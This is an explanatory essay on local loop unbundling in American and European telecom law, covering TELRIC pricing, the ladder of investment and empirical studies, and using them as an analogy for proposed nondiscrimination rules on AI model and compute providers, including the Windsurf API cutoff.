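# Local loop unbundling as an analogy for mandated access to AI compute and models

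## What did local loop unbundling require, and how were prices set?

Local loop unbundling is a legal duty on an established telephone company to lease competitors the lines that run into its customers' homes and offices. Congress imposed the duty in the United States in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the European Union followed with a regulation in December 2000. People ask in many industries whether the law should make a firm share an input that its rivals need. They now ask it about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them cite the telephone case. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, Jamison, Hundt and colleagues (2026) draw opposite lessons for AI from the Act. Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) when the Act became law, wants a new AI commission modelled partly on the FCC of the 1990s. Mark Jamison thinks such a body would write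 rules that freeze a fast-changing industry in place.

The AI industry has four layers, together called the AI stack. Chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic, are at the bottom. Cloud computing companies install chips in data centres and rent out the processing power, or compute. AI developers use compute to train foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that other firms can build products on. Applications, the products people use, are at the top. One company can work in several layers. Google works in all four, so it supplies firms that it also competes with. In 1996, local telephone companies were about to be in much the same position.

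### The local loop and the four duties

The local loop is the line, usually a pair of copper wires, that joins a customer's premises to the nearest telephone exchange. For most of the twentieth century, policymakers considered local telephone service a natural monopoly, a service that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (Nuechterlein and Shelanski, 2025) attributes much of that belief to how the costs are structured. A company has to dig trenches and lay wires before it serves anybody, and it often cannot put them to another use if the business fails, so the cost is sunk. Connecting one more customer to a finished network costs very little. A second company would therefore spend nearly as much as the first and spread the cost over fewer customers. On busy routes between large cities, MCI, a long-distance company, could carry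 business calls at a profit with a small share of the traffic, but a suburban street generated too few calls to pay for a second set of lines.

Loops accounted for about $109 billion of telephone plant in 1995, or 48 percent of the network, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002). The break-up of AT&T in the 1980s had separated the long-distance business from the local Bell companies, but each Bell company kept its local monopoly.

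The 1996 Act addressed that monopoly with four duties that people often confuse, all in section 251 (U.S. Code, *Interconnection*, 2011). Interconnection requires a network owner to exchange calls with a rival's network, so that customers of the small network can reach everyone on the large one. Number portability lets customers keep their telephone number when they change companies. Resale requires the incumbent (the established owner of the network) to sell its finished retail service at a wholesale price to an entrant (a new competitor), which then markets the service under its own name. Unbundling requires the incumbent to lease separate parts of its network to an entrant, which supplies the rest.

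Interconnection and portability mainly help rivals that have their own lines. Resale and unbundling are meant for rivals without lines, and they place a much heavier burden on the incumbent. Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who both worked at the FCC in the years after the Act, regard portability as cheap and plainly useful and reserve their criticism for compulsory leasing. Anyone proposing telecom-style rules for AI therefore has to specify which duty they mean.

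### The duty to lease under the 1996 Act

Section 251(c)(3) required incumbents to lease "network elements" to any telecommunications company that asked, at any technically feasible point, on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. An element could be a physical thing, such as a loop or a switch, or a function, such as caller ID or a billing database. The incumbent also had to make room in its buildings for the entrant's equipment (collocation). These duties applied to companies that were providing local service in an area on February 8, 1996, with exemptions for rural ones. Regulators did not first have to find that a company held market power.

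Congress limited the unbundling duty in section 251(d)(2). When the FCC listed the elements to be shared, it had to consider whether access to proprietary elements was "necessary", and whether going without an element would "impair" the entrant's ability to offer its service. Justice Stephen Breyer explained the idea in *Verizon* with a railway bridge. A regulator who wants competing trains between two cities, but knows that a second bridge over the Mississippi would be a waste, orders the owner of the existing bridge to share it, and the railways still compete over everything else.

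The hard part is deciding which facilities must be shared. An entrant that has to buy its own switch may pay more than one that leases, and the FCC at first treated any increase in cost as impairment. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1999 in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board*, the first of several court defeats for the sharing rules.

An entrant and an incumbent first had to negotiate in good faith. From the 135th day after the request, either could ask the state utility commission to arbitrate, and the commission then set prices by a method that the FCC prescribed. Incumbents had a strong incentive to delay, so Congress offered the largest of them, the Bell companies, entry into long distance once they had opened their local markets. The settlement of the AT&T case had kept them out of long distance until then. Jamison and colleagues call this a "grand bargain" because the long-distance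 companies were to enter local service at the same time.

### What the entrant leased and what it supplied

Entrants used the leasing right in several ways, and the amount they built themselves varied a great deal.

| Arrangement | What the entrant leased | What the entrant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | The whole line from the customer to the exchange | Equipment in the exchange, the onward network, sales and billing |
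| Line sharing | Only the line's higher frequencies, which carry data; the incumbent went on providing voice calls | Broadband equipment in the exchange, the onward data network, sales and billing |
| UNE-P | Loop, switching and transport between exchanges, already connected | Sales, billing and customer service |

An entrant that used the "unbundled network element platform" (UNE-P) built nothing. The FCC did not require entrants to own any facilities to qualify, and it barred incumbents from separating already connected elements before handing them over. Both positions survived the 1999 case and made UNE-P possible.

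UNE-P and resale are physically hard to tell apart, since both carry the call over the incumbent's network from end to end, but they were priced differently. The Act tied the resale price to the incumbent's retail price, while the price of a leased element was based on its cost. When the costs of the elements added up to much less than the retail price, an entrant did better to order UNE-P. The Court cited FCC figures for June 2001 in which 26 percent of entrants leased loops with switching, 18 percent leased loops without it, 23 percent resold the incumbent's service, and 33 percent used their own facilities.

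### TELRIC

A lease rate that is too high discourages competitors from entering, while one that is too low discourages companies from building networks. Section 252(d)(1) only outlined how to set the rate, which had to be based on the cost of providing the element and could include a reasonable profit. A state commission could not set it through the traditional proceeding, in which regulators add up what a utility has invested and allow a return on the total. The Court read this restriction as a response to a century of experience in which utilities held all the relevant information and used it to inflate the total.

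In August 1996 the FCC adopted a pricing method based on total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. This is what an element would cost if a company built the network today with the most efficient technology available and the cheapest layout, keeping only the incumbent's exchange buildings where they are. TELRIC includes operating expenses, depreciation and the cost of capital, and the price adds a share of common costs. The Court gives the example of a loop that would cost $100 to build. Interest at 10 percent comes to $10 a year, depreciation over about 11 years to $9, and operating expenses to $1, so the annual TELRIC is $20.

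A second example, also illustrative, shows what turned on the choice between old costs and new ones. Suppose a loop cost the incumbent $1,000 to build and would cost $600 today. The level annual payment that recovers a sum C over n years at interest rate r is

$$\frac{rC}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

At 10 percent over 20 years, the payment on $1,000 is $117.46 a year, or $9.79 a month. On $600 it is $70.48 a year, or $5.87 a month. The TELRIC rate saves the entrant $3.92 a month on every line, and an incumbent still recovering its original $1,000 receives that much less.

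### The incumbents' objection and the Court's answer

The incumbents' counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that under TELRIC no firm that actually spends money on a network can recover it, because rates that follow the cheapest technology drop whenever something cheaper appears. The incumbents also thought that the method would defeat its own purpose, since an entrant would have little reason to build a real network when it could lease one at the cost of an ideal one.

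The Court upheld TELRIC in May 2002 by seven votes to one. It rejected the claim that "cost" can only mean past spending, because a shopkeeper asked what his goods cost may well quote today's wholesale price. Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, argued that frictions in the scheme left entrants an incentive to build. Old exchange locations kept some loop prices above the ideal. Rates also usually held for three or four years, so an entrant with a better switch would have an advantage until lease prices fell to reflect the improvement.

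Souter also argued that cheap loops could encourage building elsewhere in the network. If the bottleneck elements lease for $100 and the rest for $10, an entrant that can make its own switch for the equivalent of $7 can enter for a total of $107. If the bottleneck price rises to $110 to cover some of the incumbent's inefficiency, an entrant with $107 to spend stays out and doesn't build its cheaper switch. This is a good argument for cheap access to elements that are truly uneconomic to duplicate, but a much weaker one for UNE-P, where the entrant leases the switch as well.

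The Court held that the incumbents had misdescribed how the rule treated depreciation and the cost of capital, since TELRIC fixed neither number. The FCC had told state commissions to start from the existing depreciation rates and returns, and to adjust them where an incumbent could prove that its risks were different. The Court thought 11.25 percent was a reasonable starting point for the return on equity because incumbents still held 91 percent of local markets.

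This concession could raise prices substantially. In the illustrative case, writing off the $600 loop over 10 years instead of 20 raises the monthly charge from $5.87 to $8.14. Raising the cost of capital to 15 percent as well brings it to $9.96, more than the original charge on the $1,000 loop. A commission that allowed for obsolescence in this way could therefore apply TELRIC and still set a price that the incumbent might have accepted. The Court doubted that loops needed such treatment, because their technology had hardly moved beyond copper and fibre in a couple of decades. Switches became obsolete faster, and AI chips raise the same difficulty.

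Finally, the majority cited the $55 billion that entrants reported investing in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, a figure the incumbents did not contest. Breyer, the lone dissenter on pricing, replied that the entrants had probably invested in spite of the rules. He argued that an incumbent had to share the savings from a successful innovation with its competitors but bore most of the losses from failures alone. The $55 billion figure cannot settle this dispute, and Souter conceded that the Court had no idea whether another pricing method would have produced more investment. The Court did not need to know, because under the *Chevron* doctrine, which it has since abandoned, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court therefore held that TELRIC was a lawful choice in 2002 without deciding whether it was a good one.

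### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2887/2000* (2000) covered much less of the network. It applied to metallic loops and related facilities, such as collocation space. It excluded new fibre lines to large business users because companies were already competing to build them. From 31 December 2000, the designated operators had to publish a standard offer and meet reasonable requests for access, and could refuse only on grounds of technical feasibility or network integrity. An entrant could take the whole line or only the frequencies above the voice band, but the regulation had no counterpart to UNE-P.

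Its drafters justified the duty partly by how the former monopolies had acquired their copper networks. They argued that the monopolies had laid the copper over long periods under exclusive rights and paid for it out of monopoly profits, and that no entrant could duplicate a whole network within a reasonable time. The American impairment test did not consider how the incumbents had acquired their networks.

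Loop prices had to follow "cost-orientation", a looser standard than TELRIC. The preamble called for prices that covered the operator's appropriate costs plus a reasonable return, without creating a margin squeeze, which is a gap between wholesale and retail prices too narrow for a competitor to stay in business. National regulators chose the method, and not all of them used forward-looking costs. Cave (2005), in *Investment incentives and local loop prices*, reports that the British regulator, Ofcom, was then proposing to cut loop prices partly by returning to historical-cost valuations of copper. Historical cost could therefore favour entrants too, where the incumbent had installed its wires cheaply long ago.

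The 2000 regulation treated bitstream access more lightly. With bitstream, the incumbent runs the broadband equipment itself and hands the entrant a flow of data at some point in its network. The regulation did not require anyone to sell this service. It only preserved a nondiscrimination duty, under which an operator carrying high-speed data for third parties had to treat them as it treated its own retail business. Such a duty need not fix a price, unlike a wholesale access mandate, which requires a firm to sell an input to rivals on regulated terms.

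The Access Directive of 2002 created a general framework for regulating access. National regulators analysed markets and imposed duties on operators they found to have significant market power, which is roughly what competition lawyers call dominance. These duties ranged from transparency and nondiscrimination to compulsory access and price control. Before ordering access, regulators had to take into account whether rivals could viably use or install competing facilities. They could also use this process to require bitstream access. The 2000 regulation had likewise applied only to operators with significant market power, and it allowed cost-oriented pricing requirements to be lifted once the local market became competitive enough. In the United States, by contrast, an incumbent owed its duties because it had been providing local telephone service on a specified day in 1996.

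### The stepping-stone theory

Supporters of unbundling wanted facilities-based competition, in which each firm owns its network or other main facility, and they thought temporary leasing could lead to it. This is called the stepping-stone theory. The FCC gave a cautious version in 1999, when it called leased elements, at least in some situations, a "transitional arrangement" for young competitors that were still gathering customers and building networks. The theory is appealing because a firm that already has customers in a town knows much more about the demand for a new network there than a firm that has none.

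In Europe the idea took the form of the ladder of investment, which the British economist Martin Cave proposed in a 2001 report to the European Commission. In Cave's 2005 paper for the French regulator, an entrant starts most easily by reselling the incumbent's finished broadband product. It can then replace the incumbent's internet connection, backbone network, links from the backbone to the exchange and finally exchange equipment with its own, until it leases only the loop. The last step would be to build its own loop. Cave added methods for judging how easily an entrant could replicate each asset in *Encouraging infrastructure competition via the ladder of investment*.

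Cave thought entrants would need prompting to climb the ladder. Bourreau, Doğan and Manant (2010), in *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach*, describe the obstacle as a replacement effect: an entrant that builds gives up its profits from leasing, so higher leasing profits weaken its incentive to build. Cave's remedy was for the regulator to raise the charge for each level of access over time, or to announce a date on which access would end. For the loop, he suggested a low initial price to make it worthwhile for entrants to invest in everything beyond the loop, with a prospect of increases once they had enough customers to consider replacing it. In 2005, Ofcom was already encouraging entrants to climb the lower rungs. It had widened the gap between BT's prices for more complete and less complete wholesale products, and BT had agreed not to cut the price of one of the more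 complete products until competitors had taken 1.5 million unbundled loops.

In Cave's original ladder, as Bourreau and colleagues read it, only one level of access is open at a time. Many regulators adopted the ladder without this restriction. The European Regulators Group, which brought the national agencies together, preferred to keep several levels open, arguing that regions and business models differ. Bourreau and colleagues, whose research France Telecom partly funded, object that entrants have less reason to move up while a comfortable lower level remains available. The objection nevertheless follows from Cave's own premises. His theory predicts new networks only where a regulator is willing to raise access prices on schedule for entrants whose businesses depend on that access. Later studies found only partial support for the theory.

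## Did unbundling increase competition and investment?

Unbundling brought many new sellers of telephone and broadband service into the United States and Britain. It is harder to establish whether unbundling increased investment, or whether entrants that began by leasing later built their own networks. American regulators abandoned most of the leasing rules between 2003 and 2005, just as British regulators were getting theirs to work, so economists can compare the two policies. But the countries differed in other ways, above all in how many homes could get cable.

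### The American rules in court

The FCC wrote broad sharing rules in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and courts rejected at least part of each version. In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's test for when lack of access would impair entrants. Justice Breyer added an economic reason, which Nuechterlein and Shelanski quote with approval. He expected meaningful competition to emerge in the parts of a business that firms do not share. An entrant that leases the loop and the switch sells the same calls over the same equipment, and can differ from the incumbent only in price, marketing and billing.

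The federal appeals court in Washington sent the 1999 rules back in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2002). It thought the FCC was creating "completely synthetic competition", and faulted the agency for ordering line sharing without considering that cable companies already sold broadband. In 2003 the FCC gave up line sharing but tried to save UNE-P, the lease of a complete telephone service, by letting state commissions decide where entrants needed the incumbent's switches. The court rejected that plan in March 2004, in a second case of the same name, and the FCC chose not to appeal. Its next rules, in early 2005, ended the incumbents' duty to lease switches for ordinary customers, so UNE-P was no longer a regulated product.

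The Supreme Court had meanwhile closed off antitrust law as an alternative. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (January 2004), a New York law firm that bought local service from AT&T complained that Verizon filled rivals' orders badly to keep customers from leaving. The Court held that breaking the 1996 Act's sharing duties does not by itself violate antitrust law. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, that judges are poorly suited to setting the terms, and that a regulator was already supervising Verizon. American entrants therefore depended on the FCC for access, which the FCC was withdrawing by 2005.

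### What American entrants did with their leases

*Broadband Study Conducted by the Berkman Center for Internet and Society* (Lenard, 2009) summarises the findings of a 2005 book on unbundling by Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution. By the end of 2003, nearly two-thirds of entrants' lines were little more than resale of the incumbent's service, and few of the companies that entered between 1996 and 2002 survived. Crandall called most of the exercise a failed experiment. He estimated that their entry brought a net benefit of $0.8 billion in 2003, none of it to residential customers, while their capital alone cost at least $8 billion a year.

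These figures weaken the argument that the Supreme Court's majority drew from entrants' $55 billion of investment when it upheld TELRIC, because much of that money went into companies that soon failed. But not all of the failures are evidence against leasing. Telecommunications shares collapsed after 2000, and companies that had built their own long-distance fibre networks went bankrupt too. Crandall observes that the Bell companies cut capital spending sharply between 2000 and 2002 and stopped cutting once the FCC relaxed its rules in 2003. The collapse makes it harder to attribute this pattern to the rules, since spending might have recovered at about that time anyway.

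### Britain, exchange by exchange

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain, where the former monopoly, BT, had to lease its loops but the cable company, Virgin Media, did not. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) uses quarterly figures from the regulator, Ofcom, for all 5,587 of BT's local exchanges from December 2005 to December 2009. Equipping an exchange cost an entrant around £100,000, so entrants started with the large ones. By the end of 2009 they were in 36 percent of exchanges but could reach about 85 percent of lines.

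| | End of 2005 | End of 2007 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with at least one unbundling entrant | 12.4% | 31% | 36% |
| Telephone lines with a broadband subscription (all networks) | 36.5% | 56.5% | 62.6% |
| Share of broadband subscribers: BT's own retail service | 26% | 26.3% | 24.7% |
| Share: entrants using BT's bitstream | 41% | 24.2% | 15.3% |
| Share: entrants using unbundled loops | 2.2% | 25.4% | 37.7% |
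| Share: cable | 30.8% | 24% | 22.4% |

Entrants preferred cities, so a simple comparison of exchanges with and without them would credit unbundling with the advantages of city life. The economists compared changes over time instead, using exchanges in England and Wales and the equation

$$y_{it} = \eta_i + \tau_t + \beta_t N_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + u_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is broadband take-up at exchange $i$ in quarter $t$, and $N_{it}$ is 1 if an entrant has installed equipment there and 0 if not. The term $\eta_i$ controls for the exchange's permanent characteristics, $\tau_t$ for national growth, and $X_{it}$ for income and cable coverage, while $u_{it}$ is the error term. The coefficient $\beta_t$ then measures the difference that entry made to take-up.

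At the start of the period, entry through unbundling raised broadband take-up by about 2.5 percentage points. The gain shrank by roughly 0.4 points a quarter and then became a loss. As a check, the economists used a method that predicts entry from the size of an exchange and its distance from the main network. This gave a gain of 1.7 points at the end of 2007 and a loss of 4.2 points two years later. The two methods give different dates for the end of the gain, but both indicate that households got broadband sooner because of unbundling, and that the number who eventually had it did not increase. Cable raised take-up by about 2 points, and that effect lasted. Most of the early gain from unbundling came in places without cable.

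The first draft of *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2012) reported little or no effect on take-up, but the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2015 reports the early gain. The most likely reason is that the 2015 version lets the effect of entry change over time. It also includes an estimate that assumes a constant effect from 2005 to 2009, which shows a loss of 1 point because it averages the early gains with the later losses.

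Both versions find that unbundling entrants offered higher quality. In a summary of the draft, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven report that, in a million speed tests from 2009, entrants' customers had connections 20.1 percent faster than BT's, and cable customers had connections 78 percent faster. BT did not raise its own speeds where it faced entrants. An entrant with its own equipment in the exchange could offer a faster line, whereas one using bitstream had to sell what BT supplied. This fits Breyer's point about the unshared parts. Some of the 20 percent difference may arise because customers who wanted fast connections chose entrants. The tests also cover only one year, and without price data the economists could not estimate the total benefit to consumers.

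### What the separation of Openreach added

BT had been required to unbundle its local loops since 2001, but by late 2005 entrants were leasing only 200,000 of them. *Next Generation Connectivity* (2010), an international review that the FCC commissioned from Harvard's Berkman Center, attributes this to subtle resistance by BT. Ofcom then secured a functional separation, in which BT put its local network into a new unit, Openreach, that had to serve BT's retail business and its rivals alike. By the end of 2008 entrants were leasing 5.5 million loops, and broadband prices had fallen by more than 16 percent a year since 2006. As of 2014, Nardotto and colleagues knew of no discrimination complaint since the separation.

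Openreach may not account for the whole increase, because Ofcom's changes to wholesale prices were also making it more profitable for entrants to install equipment, and demand for broadband was growing quickly. The British exchange data begin after the separation, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these causes. The years before 2005 are more informative, because they show that a right to lease may be worth little while the company that fills the orders competes for the same customers. In 2017 BT agreed to go further and make Openreach a legally separate company, though still within the BT group.

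### Investment across Europe

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied investment directly, using the accounts of more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. They measured investment as the change in a company's tangible assets, and regulation as the average of five yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a country required full unbundling, line sharing or bitstream access.

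Regulators respond to investment as well as influencing it, which makes the effect of access rules hard to isolate. To correct for this, Grajek and Röller predicted each country's rules partly from its government's politics and the rules in similar countries, factors that should not directly affect telephone companies' investment. With this correction, they found that stricter access rules reduced incumbents' investment and raised entrants' combined investment. Without it, they found no significant effect on either, so the result depends heavily on whether the correction is sound. They also found that regulators made access easier for entrants after incumbents had invested more. An incumbent that expects this has a reason to invest less, whatever the current lease price.

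Grajek and Röller estimated that a 0.5 increase in the index cut incumbents' assets by 47 percent in the long run and raised entrants' by 96 percent. The index changed by about that much on average in the older member states between 1997 and 2002. Because incumbents were much larger, the estimated net effect was a loss of €16.4 billion for the EU, almost 23 percent of all infrastructure.

That total is unreliable because it treats changes in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A fall of 0.47 in a logarithm is a fall of 37.5 percent, and a rise of 0.96 is a rise of 161 percent. Applied to the paper's averages (€2.35 billion of assets for an incumbent and €463 million for all the entrants in a country), these percentages imply that the incumbent loses about €880 million and the entrants gain about €750 million. Over 25 member states, the number that the published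 total implies, the net loss is roughly €3 billion. The correction does not change the direction of either effect.

Individual entrants appear to have invested less as access became easier, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Total investment by entrants still grew because there were more of them. Grajek and Röller did not study consumer prices and say that their results cannot settle whether regulation was good for welfare. In seminar slides, Grajek and Röller (2011) disclosed that Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, had initiated and supported the work.

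### American broadband after line sharing

The FCC ended line sharing in early 2003, which allows a test of what happens when an unbundling rule is withdrawn. Until then, line sharing let entrants sell DSL (broadband over copper) for far less than it cost to lease the whole loop. Cable companies never had to share their networks. Hazlett and Caliskan (2008), in *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation*, extended DSL's growth before 2003 as a straight line and compared it with actual growth afterward. By the end of 2006, DSL had about 65 percent more subscribers than that trend would have produced, a difference of eight to ten million households.

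A general rise in demand for broadband should have lifted cable as well. *Berkman Center Broadband Study*, Hazlett's 2009 presentation to the FCC, put cable only 11 percent above its own trend. This comparison makes the DSL result harder to dismiss, but it cannot rule out causes specific to DSL. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a straight line fitted to the slow early years will underestimate later take-up. Cable had 11.3 million subscribers at the end of 2002 and DSL had 5.5 million, so DSL may have reached its fast phase later. British take-up also grew quickly from 2005 to 2009, while unbundling was expanding. The American figures are reasonable evidence that line sharing at a very low price held DSL back. They are weaker evidence about unbundling in general, because entrants could still lease whole loops after 2003.

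### The Berkman review and its critics

Researchers at the Berkman Center, led by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, reached the opposite conclusion from Hazlett. They compared broadband in rich countries and judged that open access rules, including unbundling and bitstream, had played a core role in most of the countries that performed best. They also compared the offers of 78 companies. The highest prices for the lowest speeds came mostly from American and Canadian firms, in markets where one telephone company competed with one cable company. The best offers came mostly from markets that also had entrants using leased facilities.

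Such comparisons can mislead because countries with effective regulators may also have denser cities or more public investment. Some of Berkman's own cases also fit its argument poorly. Switzerland did well for years without effective unbundling, and early entrants in South Korea relied on access to cable networks rather than telephone lines.

Lenard, who headed the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that the 2009 draft ignored most of the American experience and several unfavourable studies. One was by Scott Wallsten and Stephanie Hausladen, who found that among 27 European countries between 2002 and 2007, those with more unbundled lines per head had fewer fibre connections. That is a correlation, and good copper broadband may itself reduce demand for fibre. Lenard also cited Jerry Hausman and Gregory Sidak, who concluded in a 2005 paper that unbundling had achieved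 its aims in none of the five countries they examined. Most of Britain's unbundling happened after that paper was published.

The final Berkman report included a review of 57 studies. Of the 15 on take-up, six found positive effects, three found negative effects, and six were unclear. Companies with a direct interest in the outcome had sponsored 13 of the 23 papers on investment. The reviewers set aside 17 of the 23 as purely theoretical or seriously flawed. Of the remaining six, two found positive effects and one found a negative effect. The reviewers gave more weight to country studies, which favoured open access more clearly but depend more on the writer's judgement. The FCC left Berkman's findings out of its National Broadband Plan in March 2010, according to Harvard Law School's *Berkman broadband study stresses open access*.

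### How far entrants climbed

Supporters of the stepping-stone theory expected entrants to lease access first and later build their own networks. *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures* (Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin, 2014) treats this progression as a ladder with three rungs: bitstream, the unbundled loop and the entrant's own access network. The evidence for the steps between them differs a great deal, so it helps to judge each step separately.

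Entrants did move from bitstream to the loop. In Britain, the share of subscribers on bitstream fell by 26 percentage points in four years, while the share on unbundled loops rose by 35. The Berkman Center cites figures from the entrants' trade association that show the same shift in most European countries with data, including France, Germany and Italy. In making this move, entrants invested in exchange equipment and the links behind it, which helps explain the faster connections.

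There is much less evidence that entrants went on to replace the loop itself. British companies built little local fibre in those years, and the one large rival network, Virgin Media's, dated from the 1990s and did not result from leasing. The best counterexample is the French entrant Iliad, which won customers using unbundled loops and then started laying fibre, though in 2010 it was still spending much less than it planned to. Grajek and Röller's finding that individual entrants invested less also counts against this last step.

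The result need not be the same everywhere. *Unbundling the Incumbent and Deployment of High-Speed Internet* (Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that more competition on the old copper network can encourage investment in a new network if the new technology is good enough, but otherwise discourages it. Where leased copper already serves most customers well, a new network has to be much better to repay its cost.

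### Cable, mobile and the end of the Bell monopoly

Nuechterlein and Shelanski argue that the Bell companies lost their dominance to cable and wireless companies that built their own networks, and that the leasing rules had little to do with it. The decline of the landline supports their argument. Nearly every American household had one in 1996, and only about a quarter do now. Most of the others gave up landline service, which the rules were meant to make competitive, rather than switch to a company that leased the Bells' wires.

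The decline is weaker evidence about the years when the rules were in force. Most of it came after 2005, when UNE-P was already gone, so we can't infer from it what leasing would have achieved if it had continued. Not all the departing customers went to rivals, since Bell companies owned the two largest mobile carriers of the mid-2000s, Verizon Wireless and Cingular (now part of AT&T). A mobile phone also replaces a landline for calls much more easily than it replaces a fixed broadband connection, so the end of the telephone monopoly did not guarantee competition in broadband.

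Differences in cable coverage also limit how far the American experience applies elsewhere. Grajek and Röller cite coverage of nearly 100 percent of homes in the United States, about 50 percent in Britain and Sweden, 34 percent in Poland and 8 percent in Hungary. Adding cable coverage to their model did not change their results for investment, but in the British data, unbundling increased take-up most where there was no cable. American regulators could withdraw the leasing rules and still leave most homes with a choice of two networks, whereas the same decision would have left homes in much of Europe with only one.

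### The rules since then

The duty to lease is still in the 1996 Act, but little of it remains in practice. In October 2020 the FCC decided to phase out the duty for many of the elements still on its list, including basic copper loops in urban areas, but kept it for some, mainly in rural areas. In the European Union, a 2018 code replaced the Access Directive but still ties access duties to significant market power. The proposed Digital Networks Act would replace the code with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and organise the move from copper to fibre. Once an operator switches off its copper, the original local loop is no longer there to unbundle, and regulators have to decide whether rivals should get access to the fibre, to the underground ducts that carry it, or to neither.

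## What access to AI compute and models has been proposed or ordered?

American regulators had dropped most of the leasing rules by 2005, but proposals for AI have revived the idea of opening a powerful firm's facilities to its rivals. Most of them borrow from the older law of common carriers, businesses such as railways and telephone companies that must serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. Few would bring back unbundling itself, and none would make cloud companies or AI developers lease compute or models at a price a regulator calculates from cost. European regulators have ordered something similar, but for Google's search data.

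| Duty | What the owner of the facility must do | Closest precedent in telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination | Treat similar customers alike, including its own businesses | Common-carrier rules in the Communications Act of 1934 |
| Interoperability and portability | Connect with rivals' systems and let customers take their data elsewhere | Interconnection and number portability |
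| Access at a regulated price | Sell the input to rivals at a price that a regulator controls | Unbundling, with TELRIC |
| Separation | Give up either the facility or the businesses that compete with its customers | The break-up of AT&T; Openreach, in a milder form |
| Public provision | Nothing, because the government pays for a facility of its own | The first American telegraph line, which Congress funded |

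Public provision comes last because it demands the most from taxpayers.

### Equal treatment for customers of AI models

AI developers sell other companies access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. Many also sell applications that compete with those customers' products. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes that Congress forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between similarly situated customers in access, speed, price or quality of service. Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre that turns research into draft legislation, and Akhil Rajan is a graduate student at Yale.

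Their sample statute takes its central wording from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by telephone companies. The ban would cover charges, usage limits, delays, reliability and the availability of new model versions. The provider's own applications count as customers, as do companies that it invests in, partners with or receives investment from. A developer that gave its own coding tool a new model weeks before anyone else could therefore face a complaint.

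The statute would also make it an offence for a provider to favour its affiliates when compute runs short, charge customers for switching models, or use an application's confidential business information to compete with it. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. These duties would apply to every company that offers a foundation model, however small, whereas the 1996 Act imposed its leasing duty only on incumbents.

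Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably. They would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or companies on federal sanctions and security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for fraud and security risks, but their draft words it incorrectly. Read literally, the clause means that the statute does not require providers to protect against malicious activity, though it was evidently intended to allow them to. Under that wording, a provider that cut off a suspected hacker would have to argue that its discrimination was reasonable.

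The case for the rule depends on how much power model providers have. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic took 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. OpenAI held half the market at the end of 2023. Sceptics see this turnover as a sign of healthy competition. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that it may be a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has power over its customers for a few months, long enough to ruin a startup. They give no evidence that leaders have raised prices in those months, so their argument relies mainly on examples of developers refusing service.

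### The Windsurf case

Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose AI coding tool ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. On May 5, 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, before anyone had announced a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the startup's API access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some Windsurf users left for competing tools.

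OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never closed. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the rest of the company.

Ramzanali and Rajan think Anthropic had a further motive, because Windsurf competed with its own coding agent, Claude Code. Later events fit Anthropic's explanation better. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code in November 2025, but by then it was offering Claude models under its new owner, and its default model was based on Claude. Anthropic may have had both motives, and losing a supplier harms a startup whatever the reason.

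Ramzanali and Rajan maintain that their rule would have prevented the cutoff. This is less certain than they suggest, because the rule protects only "similarly situated" customers, and a court might well decide that a company about to join Anthropic's chief rival was in a different situation from the rest. The same difficulty arises with xAI, a rival developer that Anthropic reportedly stopped from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor in January 2026. In that case, xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself a customer of Anthropic.

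### The common-carrier precedents

Ramzanali (2026) presented the idea to a Senate subcommittee on July 30, 2026, in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, and traced its history from the telegraph. The 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company, which he set up under a Maryland statute, required that "the first to come shall be first served". Congress made the same principle a condition of its 1860 subsidy for a transcontinental line. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by inserting the words "or telephone". The FCC's 1968 *Carterfone* decision stopped AT&T from discriminating against other companies' equipment on its network, which allowed for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem.

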